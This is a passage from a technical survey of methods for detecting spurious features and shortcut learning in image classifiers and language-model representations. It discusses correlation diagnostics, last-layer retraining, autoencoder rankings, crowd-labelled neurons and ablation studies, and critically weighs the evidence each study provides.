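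Fifty flagged dimensions in one block are therefore closer to one finding than to fifty. The head's individual weights on them are also not very informative, since shifting weight from one dimension to another barely changes the score. Some blocks may result from the makeup of the sample. In the worked example, the pure core dimension z₁ and the pure spurious dimension z₂ are uncorrelated on a balanced sample but have a correlation of 0.45 on data with the training proportions. A comparison of the blocks in two networks is therefore fair only if both networks process the same balanced images.

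Park and colleagues also tested whether redundancy increases reliance on the planted bias, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards squared correlations between dimensions. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell quickly, while accuracy on the other images held up fairly well. With a 95% pairing of digit and colour, an ordinary network misclassified 20% of the bias-conflicting images in its training set. With the added term it misclassified 96%, so it relied almost entirely on colour. A network that has room for only a few features will presumably keep whichever predict the label most easily. If so, low effective rank is a warning sign only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the class.

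They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the input images from each frozen representation. The decoder recovered both digit and colour well from the ordinary biased network. Digits reconstructed from the network with the added term were blurred and often changed into the digit that usually went with the colour. The ordinary network therefore still encoded the digit, although it often failed to use it.

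### Dependence on the bias and worst-group accuracy

*Correct-N-Contrast* estimated the mutual information of the representation with the class label, I(φ; y), and with the bias attribute, I(φ; b), and compared these estimates with accuracy. On Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy was especially low when the representation contained more information about the colour than about the digit, even if it still contained a lot about the digit.

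The comparison is more informative on Waterbirds and CelebA, where *Correct-N-Contrast* varied the training method and kept the dataset the same. In its full form, the method trains a network to give similar representations to images of the same class for which an earlier, biased model made different predictions, and dissimilar representations to images of different classes for which that model made the same prediction. The variants relax these rules. Mutual information is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

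| How the method chose pairs | Waterbirds: worst group | I(φ; y) | I(φ; b) | CelebA: worst group | I(φ; y) | I(φ; b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.5% | 0.356 | 0.002 | 88.8% | 0.244 | 0.145 |
| Pushes apart by prediction only | 86.1% | 0.350 | 0.016 | 75.0% | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Pushes apart by class only | 82.2% | 0.359 | 0.160 | 79.2% | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| Uses class only for all pairs | 62.3% | 0.359 | 0.484 | 61.5% | 0.229 | 0.322 |

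On Waterbirds, information about the class hardly varies, and worst-group accuracy falls steadily as information about the background increases. The pattern on CelebA is similar with one exception, which may be noise because the 75.0% result has a standard deviation of 5.9 points. However, the full method did equally well on both datasets even though its CelebA representation contained far more information about the bias attribute, so an amount that is harmless in one dataset could be harmful in another.

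*Correct-N-Contrast* explains the relationship with a bound. Let L_align be the average distance between the representations of same-class images with different bias attributes (for classes with more than two groups, the largest such average). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in the worst group of a class exceeds the average loss for that class by at most

$$B\,C_1\,L_{\text{align}}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(m/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

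B limits the size of the head's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the head's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has m groups, and the smallest has n_min training images. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have nearly the same representation, a head with small weights cannot produce very different outputs for them.

Under the bound, a large distance between the groups permits a large gap in accuracy but does not guarantee one, because the head may give no weight to the directions in which the groups differ. The bound is also loose for small groups. With 56 waterbirds on land and δ = 0.05, its second term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss.

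### New heads on the same features

In these comparisons, each network's features and head changed together. Last-layer retraining changes only the head and so leaves the correlations as they were. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it reduces errors well beyond Waterbirds:

| Dataset and cue | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
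| CelebA, gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate), negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| Colored MNIST, 95% pairing | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| Colored MNIST, 99.5% pairing | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| Colored MNIST, 100% pairing | 0.0% | 77.3% |

In the last row, colour predicted the class perfectly in training, so the network never had to learn the digits, yet a new head could still identify them. But when Kirichenko and colleagues paired cars and trucks perfectly with the digits 0 and 1, a new head could not reliably tell the vehicles apart. It did about as well as a head fitted to a network trained on the digits alone, which reached 61.4%.

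The Waterbirds result also depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. When the network started from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% with the original head and only 53.9% with the new one. On CelebA, which has far more training images, a new head reached 85.0% even without pretraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found a simple rule for how bird and background combine, which they call *logit additivity*. They ran a trained network on the complete image, on the bird against plain grey, and on the background alone, and found that

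$$f(\text{bird on background})\approx f(\text{bird})+f(\text{background})$$

If the logit were exactly additive in bird and background, moving any bird from land to water would change its score by the same amount. The average shift, Δ, would then equal the shift for each image, so it could not hide opposite effects that cancel. Additivity fits what Chew and Wang observed in Dominoes. If some positions respond to the object and others to its surroundings, averaging the positions and applying a linear head adds the two contributions. The logit can be additive even when single dimensions mix the two, as with z₃ = y + b + noise, so additivity does not imply that the network has separate bird and background neurons.

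In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later tested why a new head helps. On four datasets, they found that the representations of each class did not collapse onto a single point within the usual number of training steps. This counted against their initial hypothesis that the largest group dominates such a point and that fresh data allow the head to escape that group's influence. They then varied the size of the rare groups relative to the common ones from 5% to 100%, separately for the original training and for the new head. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when the data for the new head were better balanced than the original training data. A new head also had similar worst-group accuracy to a whole network trained on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

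The balance of the data used to train the head can therefore strongly affect reliance on the spurious feature without changing the diagnostic plot. Balanced data can be hard to obtain. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that very few suitable samples may be available when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong.

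Retraining the head does not completely remove reliance on the planted feature. Chew and Wang's core share, applied to the model's output on Dominoes, was 69.9% for the ordinary network, 81.6% after retraining the head on balanced data, and 95.6% for a network trained without the planted correlation. They attribute the remaining reliance to mixed dimensions, which a head cannot drop without also losing information about the object. When they kept the convolutional layers unchanged but replaced the averaging step with a trainable one that could weight positions differently, the core share rose to 95.2%. In principle, a head can also cancel the digit by subtracting one mixed dimension from another, but these results suggest that the retrained head did so only partly.

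### A colour that the task does not need

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) tinted the pictures of clothes in the FashionMNIST dataset with ten colours and varied how closely the colour followed the type of garment. At each level of correlation, they trained five convolutional networks and used linear probes to predict the colour from the activations. The probes could still predict the colour when it was random with respect to the label, and therefore useless for predicting the label.

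Since a linear probe succeeded, the correlation diagnostic would also have found dimensions that correlated with colour, even though the networks had no reason to use colour. Walker and colleagues call the colour spurious here because the network represents it without using it. Under the usual definitions, a random colour is irrelevant rather than spurious, since it does not predict the label even in the training data.

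They also argue that a ReLU network can treat two kinds of input as distinct features only if some layer separates them linearly, but that this separation is not sufficient because later weights may be zero. To argue that it is necessary, they assume that some neuron is active for only one of the two kinds. Linear separation is not necessary for reliance in general, because a background that changes only the spread of a dimension can still cause errors.

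As an alternative to activations, Walker and colleagues propose *centroids*. The centroid of a group of layers for input x is

$$\mu(x)=J(x)^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the layers' outputs with respect to their inputs, and **1** is a vector of ones. It describes how the sum of the outputs would respond to small changes in the inputs. Probes could read colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was related to the label. This is a better match for reliance, because the derivatives contain the weights of the layers in question. It would not work for the head alone. A linear head has the same derivatives for every image, so its centroid is constant and cannot reveal the colour even if the head depends on it heavily.

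### Gender as a bundle of attributes

In CelebA, researchers chose which attribute to treat as the bias, but they did not add it to the photographs. Deng and colleagues studied what else changes when one reduces the encoding of gender. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, in some cases with a penalty that pulls together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. They then trained probes to predict twelve attributes, six of which appear here with their absolute correlation with gender:

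| Attribute | Correlation with gender | Ordinary training | With penalty | Group DRO | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eyes | 0.01 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.5% | 82.8% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Young | 0.44 | 83.9% | 81.2% | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| Heavy make-up | 0.68 | 86.5% | 76.7% | 85.5% | 70.2% |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 89.2% | 76.6% | 88.4% | 67.8% |
| Gender | 1.00 | 93.2% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 72.2% |

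The penalty used only labels for gender and hair colour, but lipstick became harder to predict by almost exactly as much as gender did. A dimension that correlates with gender may therefore respond to lipstick or make-up, and the correlation with the gender label alone is not enough to tell which. Accuracy for narrow eyes was between 85.1% and 85.3% for every network that Deng and colleagues tested, but this may not show that the penalty spares unrelated attributes. The probes may have been guessing the more common answer, in which case losing information about narrow eyes would not have lowered their accuracy.

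Confounding also affects comparisons of whole representations in this experiment. Deng and colleagues measured the angle between the line joining the average representations of the two hair colours and the line joining those of men and women. The squared cosine of this angle can approach 1 even as the penalty makes the representations of men and women with the same hair colour almost identical. Nearly all the blond people are women, so the averages for men and women differ because of hair colour even when gender itself makes no difference.

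Features that encoded gender less strongly were not reliably safer to reuse. Deng and colleagues trained new heads on the original, biased data. With the penalised group DRO network, the new head reached 64.1% accuracy in the worst group, and a probe predicted gender from the network's features with 72.2% accuracy. With the penalised network they had prepared for last-layer retraining, the probe's accuracy fell to 67.5%, but the new head reached only 44.4% in the worst group.

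### From planted to natural biases

Planted cues are often easier to separate from the object than natural ones. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different parts of the image, whereas in CelebA, gender affects most of the face. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) compared two-dimensional maps of representations and found the spurious features more separable in Waterbirds and MetaShift than in CelebA, where its editing method was also less successful. However, MetaShift consists of ordinary photographs, so natural biases are not always hard to separate. Two-dimensional maps can also distort the distances between representations.

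Natural backgrounds also carry legitimate information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 92% for objects on a black background and 86% for objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Training a new head with such mixed images made the model depend less on backgrounds but slightly lowered its accuracy on the original photographs, where the background helps to identify the object. How much a classifier should use the background in real photographs is a matter of judgement, whereas in Waterbirds the background is irrelevant to the bird's species by construction.

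A natural bias also may not be mainly in the head. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues used followed shape in only 21.4% of such images. Retraining its head on images without their natural texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Retraining the head thus achieved about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network, a far smaller share than on Waterbirds.

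Real datasets may contain many shortcuts, and a network's reliance on one can depend on which others are available. Park and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits with two background colours, of which the left matched the digit in 99% of training images and the right in 95%. The network was 96.6% accurate when only the right colour didn't match the digit, but 29.3% accurate when only the left didn't. Testing the right colour alone would have suggested that it hardly mattered, but when the left colour was already mismatched, mismatching the right one too reduced accuracy from 29.3% to 7.6%.

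Success against a planted cue may also be weak evidence that a method fixes the same model's other weaknesses. Deng and colleagues added a watermark to half of the ImageNet training images and applied their penalty to the watermark. Accuracy on a test of watermark sensitivity rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, but accuracy on four other altered versions of ImageNet, including one with random backgrounds, changed by less than two points.

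Finally, experiments with planted biases cannot show how often a flagged dimension in an ordinary model means that the model relies on the attribute. That depends on the fraction of encoded attributes that the model also uses. In a planted dataset, the experimenter largely determines this fraction by choosing a cue that is easy to learn and correlates strongly with the class.

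## Finding spurious dimensions without bias labels: class correlation and human judgement

Outside datasets with a planted bias, the bias attribute is usually unlabelled and often unknown. We can still compute each dimension's correlation with the class labels, but we have no bias correlation to compare it with. On skewed data, a dimension for water and a dimension for webbed feet would both seem to predict "waterbird" well, so someone has to look at what each responds to. Methods for this situation therefore rank the dimensions to find a few candidates, then show a person what each one represents.

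### Ranking the dimensions of an autoencoder

*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) looks for shortcuts in datasets rather than in a particular classifier. In a *variational autoencoder*, an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers (here 10 or 32) and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The model is trained without class labels to reconstruct images accurately, with a penalty that pushes the numbers towards independent normal distributions. Ideally, each number, or latent dimension, then represents one property of the image, such as its brightness.

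One ranking compares the values of a dimension zⱼ in every pair of classes and keeps the largest Wasserstein distance W:

$$\mathrm{MPWD}_j=\max_{c,c'}\,W\big(p(z_j\mid y=c),\;p(z_j\mid y=c')\big)$$

W is the average distance the values of one class would have to move to reproduce the distribution of the other. If the two distributions have the same shape, W is the difference between their averages. Unlike a correlation, W also detects unequal spread. For example, it is 1.6 for two normal distributions with the same average and standard deviations of 1 and 3. For the other ranking, Müller and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and summed the absolute weights on each dimension.

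To show what a highly ranked dimension means, they encoded an image, varied that dimension from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset, and decoded the results. For 2,533 lemon photographs sorted by quality, varying one dimension zoomed the image in and out. Most bad lemons appeared in close-up and most good ones at a distance, a shortcut that nobody had reported before.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by Wasserstein distance | Rank by classifier weight |
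|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Colored MNIST | colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Lemon quality | zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Faked speech | silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to inspect only the top three dimensions. The table makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they picked each spurious dimension from a shortlist of highly ranked ones, so a shortcut in a low-ranked dimension could not have appeared. They also knew five of the six shortcuts beforehand and tested no dataset without one, so we don't know how often a person would see a shortcut where there is none.

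The penalty can also mix the shortcut with the class. If y and b agree in 95% of images, they are strongly correlated, but y + b and y − b are uncorrelated, so the penalty favors learning the sum and the difference. Something similar may have happened with the COVID-19 data, where the positive and negative X-rays came from different collections. Varying the top dimension moved the patient closer to the scanner, but it also changed the appearance of the lungs. A person can still notice the shortcut in such a mixture, but cannot tell how much of the dimension's correlation with the class comes from the shortcut.

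### Must a shortcut correlate with the class?

Müller and colleagues call a high correlation with the class necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut. It is not sufficient because the shape of a bird's bill also correlates with the class and is not a shortcut. Whether it is necessary depends on the definition of a shortcut. A property of the data that helps predict the label must be statistically related to it, but the relation may appear only in a combination of dimensions, as in the XOR example.

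However, a classifier can depend on a dimension that is unrelated to the class, because it may be a suppressor, which cancels unwanted signal in another dimension. The rankings by classifier weight and by Wasserstein distance would then disagree, since a suppressor can have a large weight and a distance of zero. If the latent dimensions are independent, there is nothing to cancel, and a least-squares classifier gives a dimension with no class correlation a weight of zero. Treating class correlation as necessary is therefore reasonable for a well-trained autoencoder with a linear classifier, but unsafe for the neurons of an ordinary network.

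### The neurons that contribute most to a class

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and no list of their biases. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, chose neurons for inspection by their average contribution to the logit of class k:

$$\mathrm{importance}_{kj}=w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$$

Here φ̄ⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the average activation of neuron j over the training images that the model assigns to class k. *Spuriosity Rankings* applies this method to all 1,000 classes and takes the five most important neurons for each.

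Importance is closer to reliance than class correlation is, because a neuron with a weight of zero cannot be selected. But importance does not compare the class with other classes. A neuron that equals 2 for every image and has a weight of 0.5 always adds 1 to the logit, so it can rank highly without affecting which images the model assigns to the class. Activations in this layer are also never negative, so a neuron with a negative weight cannot have positive importance, and the method will tend to miss neurons that lower the logit.

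The network is a ResNet-50 with *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it and makes its neurons easier to visualise. For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most among those assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of where the activation came from, copies of the images altered to increase it, and a description of the class with three example photographs. The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three of five workers chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

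Of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs, 630 were spurious, and they involved 357 classes. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) report in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* that all five neurons were spurious in 15 classes. There are probably more spurious neurons below rank five, because in the first 232 classes Singla and Feizi found more of them at ranks four and five than at higher ranks. Nearly 64% of the spurious features were core for some other class.

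*Spuriosity Rankings* then uses the spurious neurons to sort the images of each class. An image's score is the average activation of these neurons, after standardising each neuron within the class. For 89 models, the study compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation images in each class. Every model did worse on the low-scoring images, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The variance of these gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models, and the class-by-class gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 across pairs of models. This suggests that the training data largely determine which cues models use.

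The gaps are weaker evidence of reliance because the two sets contain different photographs. An otter on land, for example, may also be smaller or partly hidden. In 15.7% of the classes, models did better without the spurious cue. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower when the cue, the body of the car, was prominent, probably because the models often classified the image as a car instead.

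Singla and Feizi added noise to selected regions of the same photographs. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any of the core regions, such as the bird's head. This is better evidence that the model relied on the water, although noisy patches are unnatural and some models tolerate them better than others.

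### Components that vary within a class

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons instead. For each class k, they multiplied every feature dimension by its weight for that class and computed the principal components of these products over the class's training images. If αₗ is the contribution of component l, the logit becomes

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{D}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

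This method does not use class correlation, because all the images have the same label. The components describe how images within the class differ, for example in whether a hummingbird is at a feeder. This resembles correlating dimensions with a bias attribute within a class, but it needs no bias labels. However, a cue present in every image of the class would hardly vary, so it might not appear in any leading component.

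For each of the 128 components with the most variance, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase αₗ. They kept the ten components whose generated images the model most confidently assigned to the class. A labeller marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five most activating training images consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class.

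They then searched nine million other photographs for images that showed the cue without the object. Four classifiers all labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The classifiers had no class for feeders and had to assign some label, so "hummingbird" is understandable. Photographs of bees on a feeder are stronger evidence that the classifiers relied on the feeder, because they still labelled these "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

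This search kept only images that the classifiers misclassified, so it shows that a cue can trigger the prediction, but not how often it does. For three cues, Neuhaus and colleagues also collected ten images each without using a model to select them. Their adversarially trained network predicted "hummingbird" for six of ten feeder images, "gondola" for eight of ten images of canals and buildings, and "flagpole" for seven of ten American flags. Removing the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logits reduced these counts to three, four and zero, and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Thirty images is a small sample, but the results support the claim that these components account for much of the network's reliance on the cues.

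### How reliable are the human labels?

In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, one machine-learning researcher marked 337 components as spurious and a second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 across 233 classes. Because the second person checked only the components that the first had marked, this step removes false alarms but cannot recover spurious components that the first missed.

The crowd workers found nearly twice as many spurious features, but they used looser criteria and some of their decisions were close. *Spuriosity Rankings* gives the example of a neuron for "Alpine ibex" that responds to mountains. Three workers said it focused on the mountain or background, and two said it focused on the animal. Neuhaus and colleagues found four neurons for "groom" that responded to almost the same images, but three were labeled "spurious" and one "core". The votes were 3 to 2 for three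 of these neurons and 4 to 1 for the other.

Such duplicates also use up places in the top five. The neuron method had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in a benchmark that Neuhaus and colleagues built from their own findings. That comparison favours their method, since they chose only classes where it had succeeded.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often crowd workers make mistakes when the correct answer is known. Asked whether an image contained a clear concept such as a lizard, workers were wrong about 13% of the time. The study recommends combining votes with Bayes' rule. For a neuron with v_s votes for "spurious" and v_c for "core", this gives

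$$\frac{P(\text{spurious}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{core}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{v_s-v_c}$$

where η is the error rate and p is the share of neurons that are truly spurious. Suppose η is also 13% for the ImageNet labels and workers err independently. The 630 spurious labels then imply that p is about 11%. A 3-to-2 vote for "spurious" would be right only 46% of the time, compared with 97% for a 4-to-1 vote, and about 80 of the 630 labels would be wrong. The actual number could well be higher, because deciding what is part of an object is harder than spotting a lizard, and an ambiguous heatmap can mislead several workers in the same way.

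Five images may also give the wrong impression of a neuron. Singla and colleagues therefore asked workers whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing across the 20% of a class's images that activated the neuron most. Most workers said yes for 96.5% of the core neurons but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, which are the neurons the method is meant to find.

Heatmaps are also poor at showing attributes that have no particular location. Müller and colleagues' heatmaps for CelebA highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, but did not indicate gender. Comparing the images that activate a neuron most and least can help. *Spuriosity Rankings* used this comparison to find a neuron in CelebA that separated people by skin colour, a possible bias that the dataset's usual gender labels would not have revealed.

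Oikarinen and colleagues object to judging neurons by their most activating images. Such images can show that a neuron responds to water, but not whether it responds to most pictures of water or what its weaker activations mean. They recommend computing the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the concept over all images. If the concept is a suspected spurious cue, this is the neuron's correlation with the bias attribute. Once a person has named the cue, others can label images for it and complete the diagnostic.

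Labelling a whole dataset for one neuron would cost about $600 with three workers per image. Oikarinen and colleagues cut such costs about 150-fold by choosing more informative images and combining votes as above. Labelling errors still weaken the measured correlation, especially for rare cues. If 13% of labels are wrong, the measured correlation is about a fifth of its true value for a cue in 1% of images, and about three quarters for a cue in half of them.

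### Using the model's errors

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, from May 2026, proposes a way to select spurious features that needs class labels but no bias labels. The method takes patches from the images that the model assigns to a class and breaks their activations down into a few concepts, each a direction in the representation with only non-negative values. An image activates a concept if its representation contains a positive amount of that concept. For each misclassified image, the method changes the representation in the direction that most reduces the error and records which concepts become active or inactive.

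Suppose the model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The bird's own features are present, so the correction should mainly add water. If the model mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction should remove water. A concept's score for a class is the average of two rates: how often correcting an image wrongly excluded from the class switches the concept on, and how often correcting an image wrongly included in the class switches it off (less any switches in the opposite direction).

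With two classes and a linear head, the correction has the same direction for every missed member of a class and the opposite direction for every false member. If the step is large enough to switch a supporting concept fully on or off, the score of such a concept simplifies to

$$S=\tfrac12\Big[1+P(\text{active}\mid\text{false member})-P(\text{active}\mid\text{missed member})\Big]$$

On misclassified images, a concept scores 1 if it always follows the model's prediction and 0 if it always follows the true class. This score better indicates what the model relies on than a class correlation over all images, where the prediction and the true class usually agree. But a core feature can also score highly. If the model mistakes landbirds with duck-like bills for waterbirds, the concept "duck-like bill" will follow the wrong predictions too.

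The method flags concepts that score above 0.55. A supporting concept that is equally common in both kinds of error scores 0.5, so this threshold is only slightly higher. Even in networks trained on digits whose colours were unrelated to the class, the method flagged an average of one to two concepts, or slightly more, depending on the images used to look for errors.

To test whether the flagged concepts matter, the study removed them from the representation without retraining the model, and compared this with removing the same number of concepts at random:

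| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, original | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the model relied on the flagged concepts. On CelebA, the results of random removal varied so much (a reported spread of 17.9 points) that the advantage of the flagged concepts is uncertain. One flagged concept seemed to represent the length or shape of hair, which would explain why the concepts correlated only weakly with gender. Small patches may not be able to capture an attribute spread over the whole face. On Colored MNIST, removal also reduced worst-group accuracy when the study used other sets of images to find errors, possibly because the concepts mixed colour with shape.

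The improved figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are still well below those that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by retraining the head with group labels, although their Waterbirds network was larger. The criterion also works only when the model makes errors. Singla and Feizi had already objected to an earlier method that selected neurons by their relation to a model's mistakes, because a model may use a spurious cue to classify every available image correctly, leaving no mistakes to reveal the cue.

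## Experiments that alter individual neurons

A correlation describes how a neuron behaves while the network runs undisturbed. To test whether the network uses the neuron, researchers can change its value and observe the output. Most who have done this studied class labels or grammatical attributes, not planted backgrounds. Their results are still relevant to the correlation diagnostic because they show how well a neuron's association with a label predicts the effect of changing the neuron.

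### Class-selective neurons

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) used the basic form of the class-selectivity index. This is the difference between a neuron's average activation on its top class and its average on the other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

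Selectivity divides the difference between a neuron's class averages by their sum, whereas correlation compares that difference with the spread of the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron averages 10.1 on waterbirds and 9.9 on landbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. Its selectivity is only 0.01, but its class correlation is 0.71 if the classes are equally common. Morcos and colleagues repeated their experiments with mutual information, which would detect such a neuron, and got similar results.

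Morcos and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time by setting it to zero for every image, and measured how much the test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective neuron tended to raise the loss less. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, but added that the result may not extend to neurons selective for features other than class, which would include backgrounds.

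In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed neurons from small networks cumulatively, in order of their mutual information with the class. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative neurons generally did the most harm. When they ranked the neurons of all layers together, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing neurons at random. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because neurons in deeper layers are individually more informative about the class but also more redundant. Correlations are therefore best compared within a single layer.

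This does not fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues found no relationship even within the later layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides damage to single classes. They studied a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing that one neuron lowered accuracy on at least one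 class by over 10 points.

The largest of 365 changes will be sizeable partly by chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the representation at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and reversed the rotation. The largest drops were smaller than those from removing the original neurons, which is further evidence that a network's own axes are not arbitrary.

Selectivity and class correlation both predicted the size of a neuron's largest drop. Zhou and colleagues correlated activations with the model's predicted probability for a class, not with the true label. A simple classifier given a neuron's correlations with all 365 classes could identify the most damaged class for only 38% of neurons, though this is far better than guessing. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some neurons matter for most classes, some for particular classes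 and some for none.

Average accuracy can hide the role of a spurious feature. Suppose removing a water neuron corrects 10% of the landbirds on water and causes errors on 10% of the waterbirds on water. Accuracy on a balanced sample would not change, even though the model had clearly used the neuron. Ablation results should therefore include the accuracy for each combination of class and bias attribute.

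### Training with more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that it had during training. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding selectivity to the training loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

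The last term contains the average selectivity index of the network's neurons, excluding those in the output layer. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%, and even at 0.12 accuracy was no worse than the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, another network's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when its mean selectivity was reduced by a factor of about 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. At the strongest setting, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

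The networks might have moved the selectivity from individual neurons into linear combinations of them, as rotating the activations would. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. A linear head needs class information in linear form, so the layers closest to it may have spread that information over more neurons.

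A network can therefore classify well even if no single neuron has a strong class correlation. A network that does have selective neurons may still use them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs, so selective neurons may also be partly a remnant of early training. In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often assume, without testing, that a property of a single neuron matters to the network.

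### Neurons that encode an attribute and neurons the model uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared these two groups of neurons directly. They studied multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word by 768 numbers per layer, and grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense. They called each of the 768 coordinates a neuron and ranked them in three ways:

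- *Linear* trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the average size of their weights.
- *Gaussian* models the neurons with a normal distribution for each value of the attribute, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the resulting probe.
- *Probeless* trains nothing and ranks neurons by the differences between group averages.

If q_j(z) is the average of neuron j over words whose attribute has the value z, the Probeless score is

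$$d_j=\sum_{z,z'}\lvert q_j(z)-q_j(z')\rvert$$

For an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons in the same order as their absolute Pearson correlation multiplied by their standard deviation. It therefore accounts for spread and correlation, but not weight, the third factor in a dimension's contribution to Δ. The diagnostic uses only correlation.

To test how well each ranking finds neurons that encode an attribute, Antverg and Belinkov trained both kinds of probe on the top-ranked neurons in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They also tried random and reversed rankings. In about half of the settings, one probe did better with neurons from a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with neurons from its own ranking. A probe's accuracy on neurons it selected is therefore a poor measure of how good the selection is. When they used the same probe for every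 ranking, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the Linear ranking for large ones. The Probeless ranking was usually behind both, perhaps because it doesn't account for the noise within each group and can pick several neurons that carry the same information.

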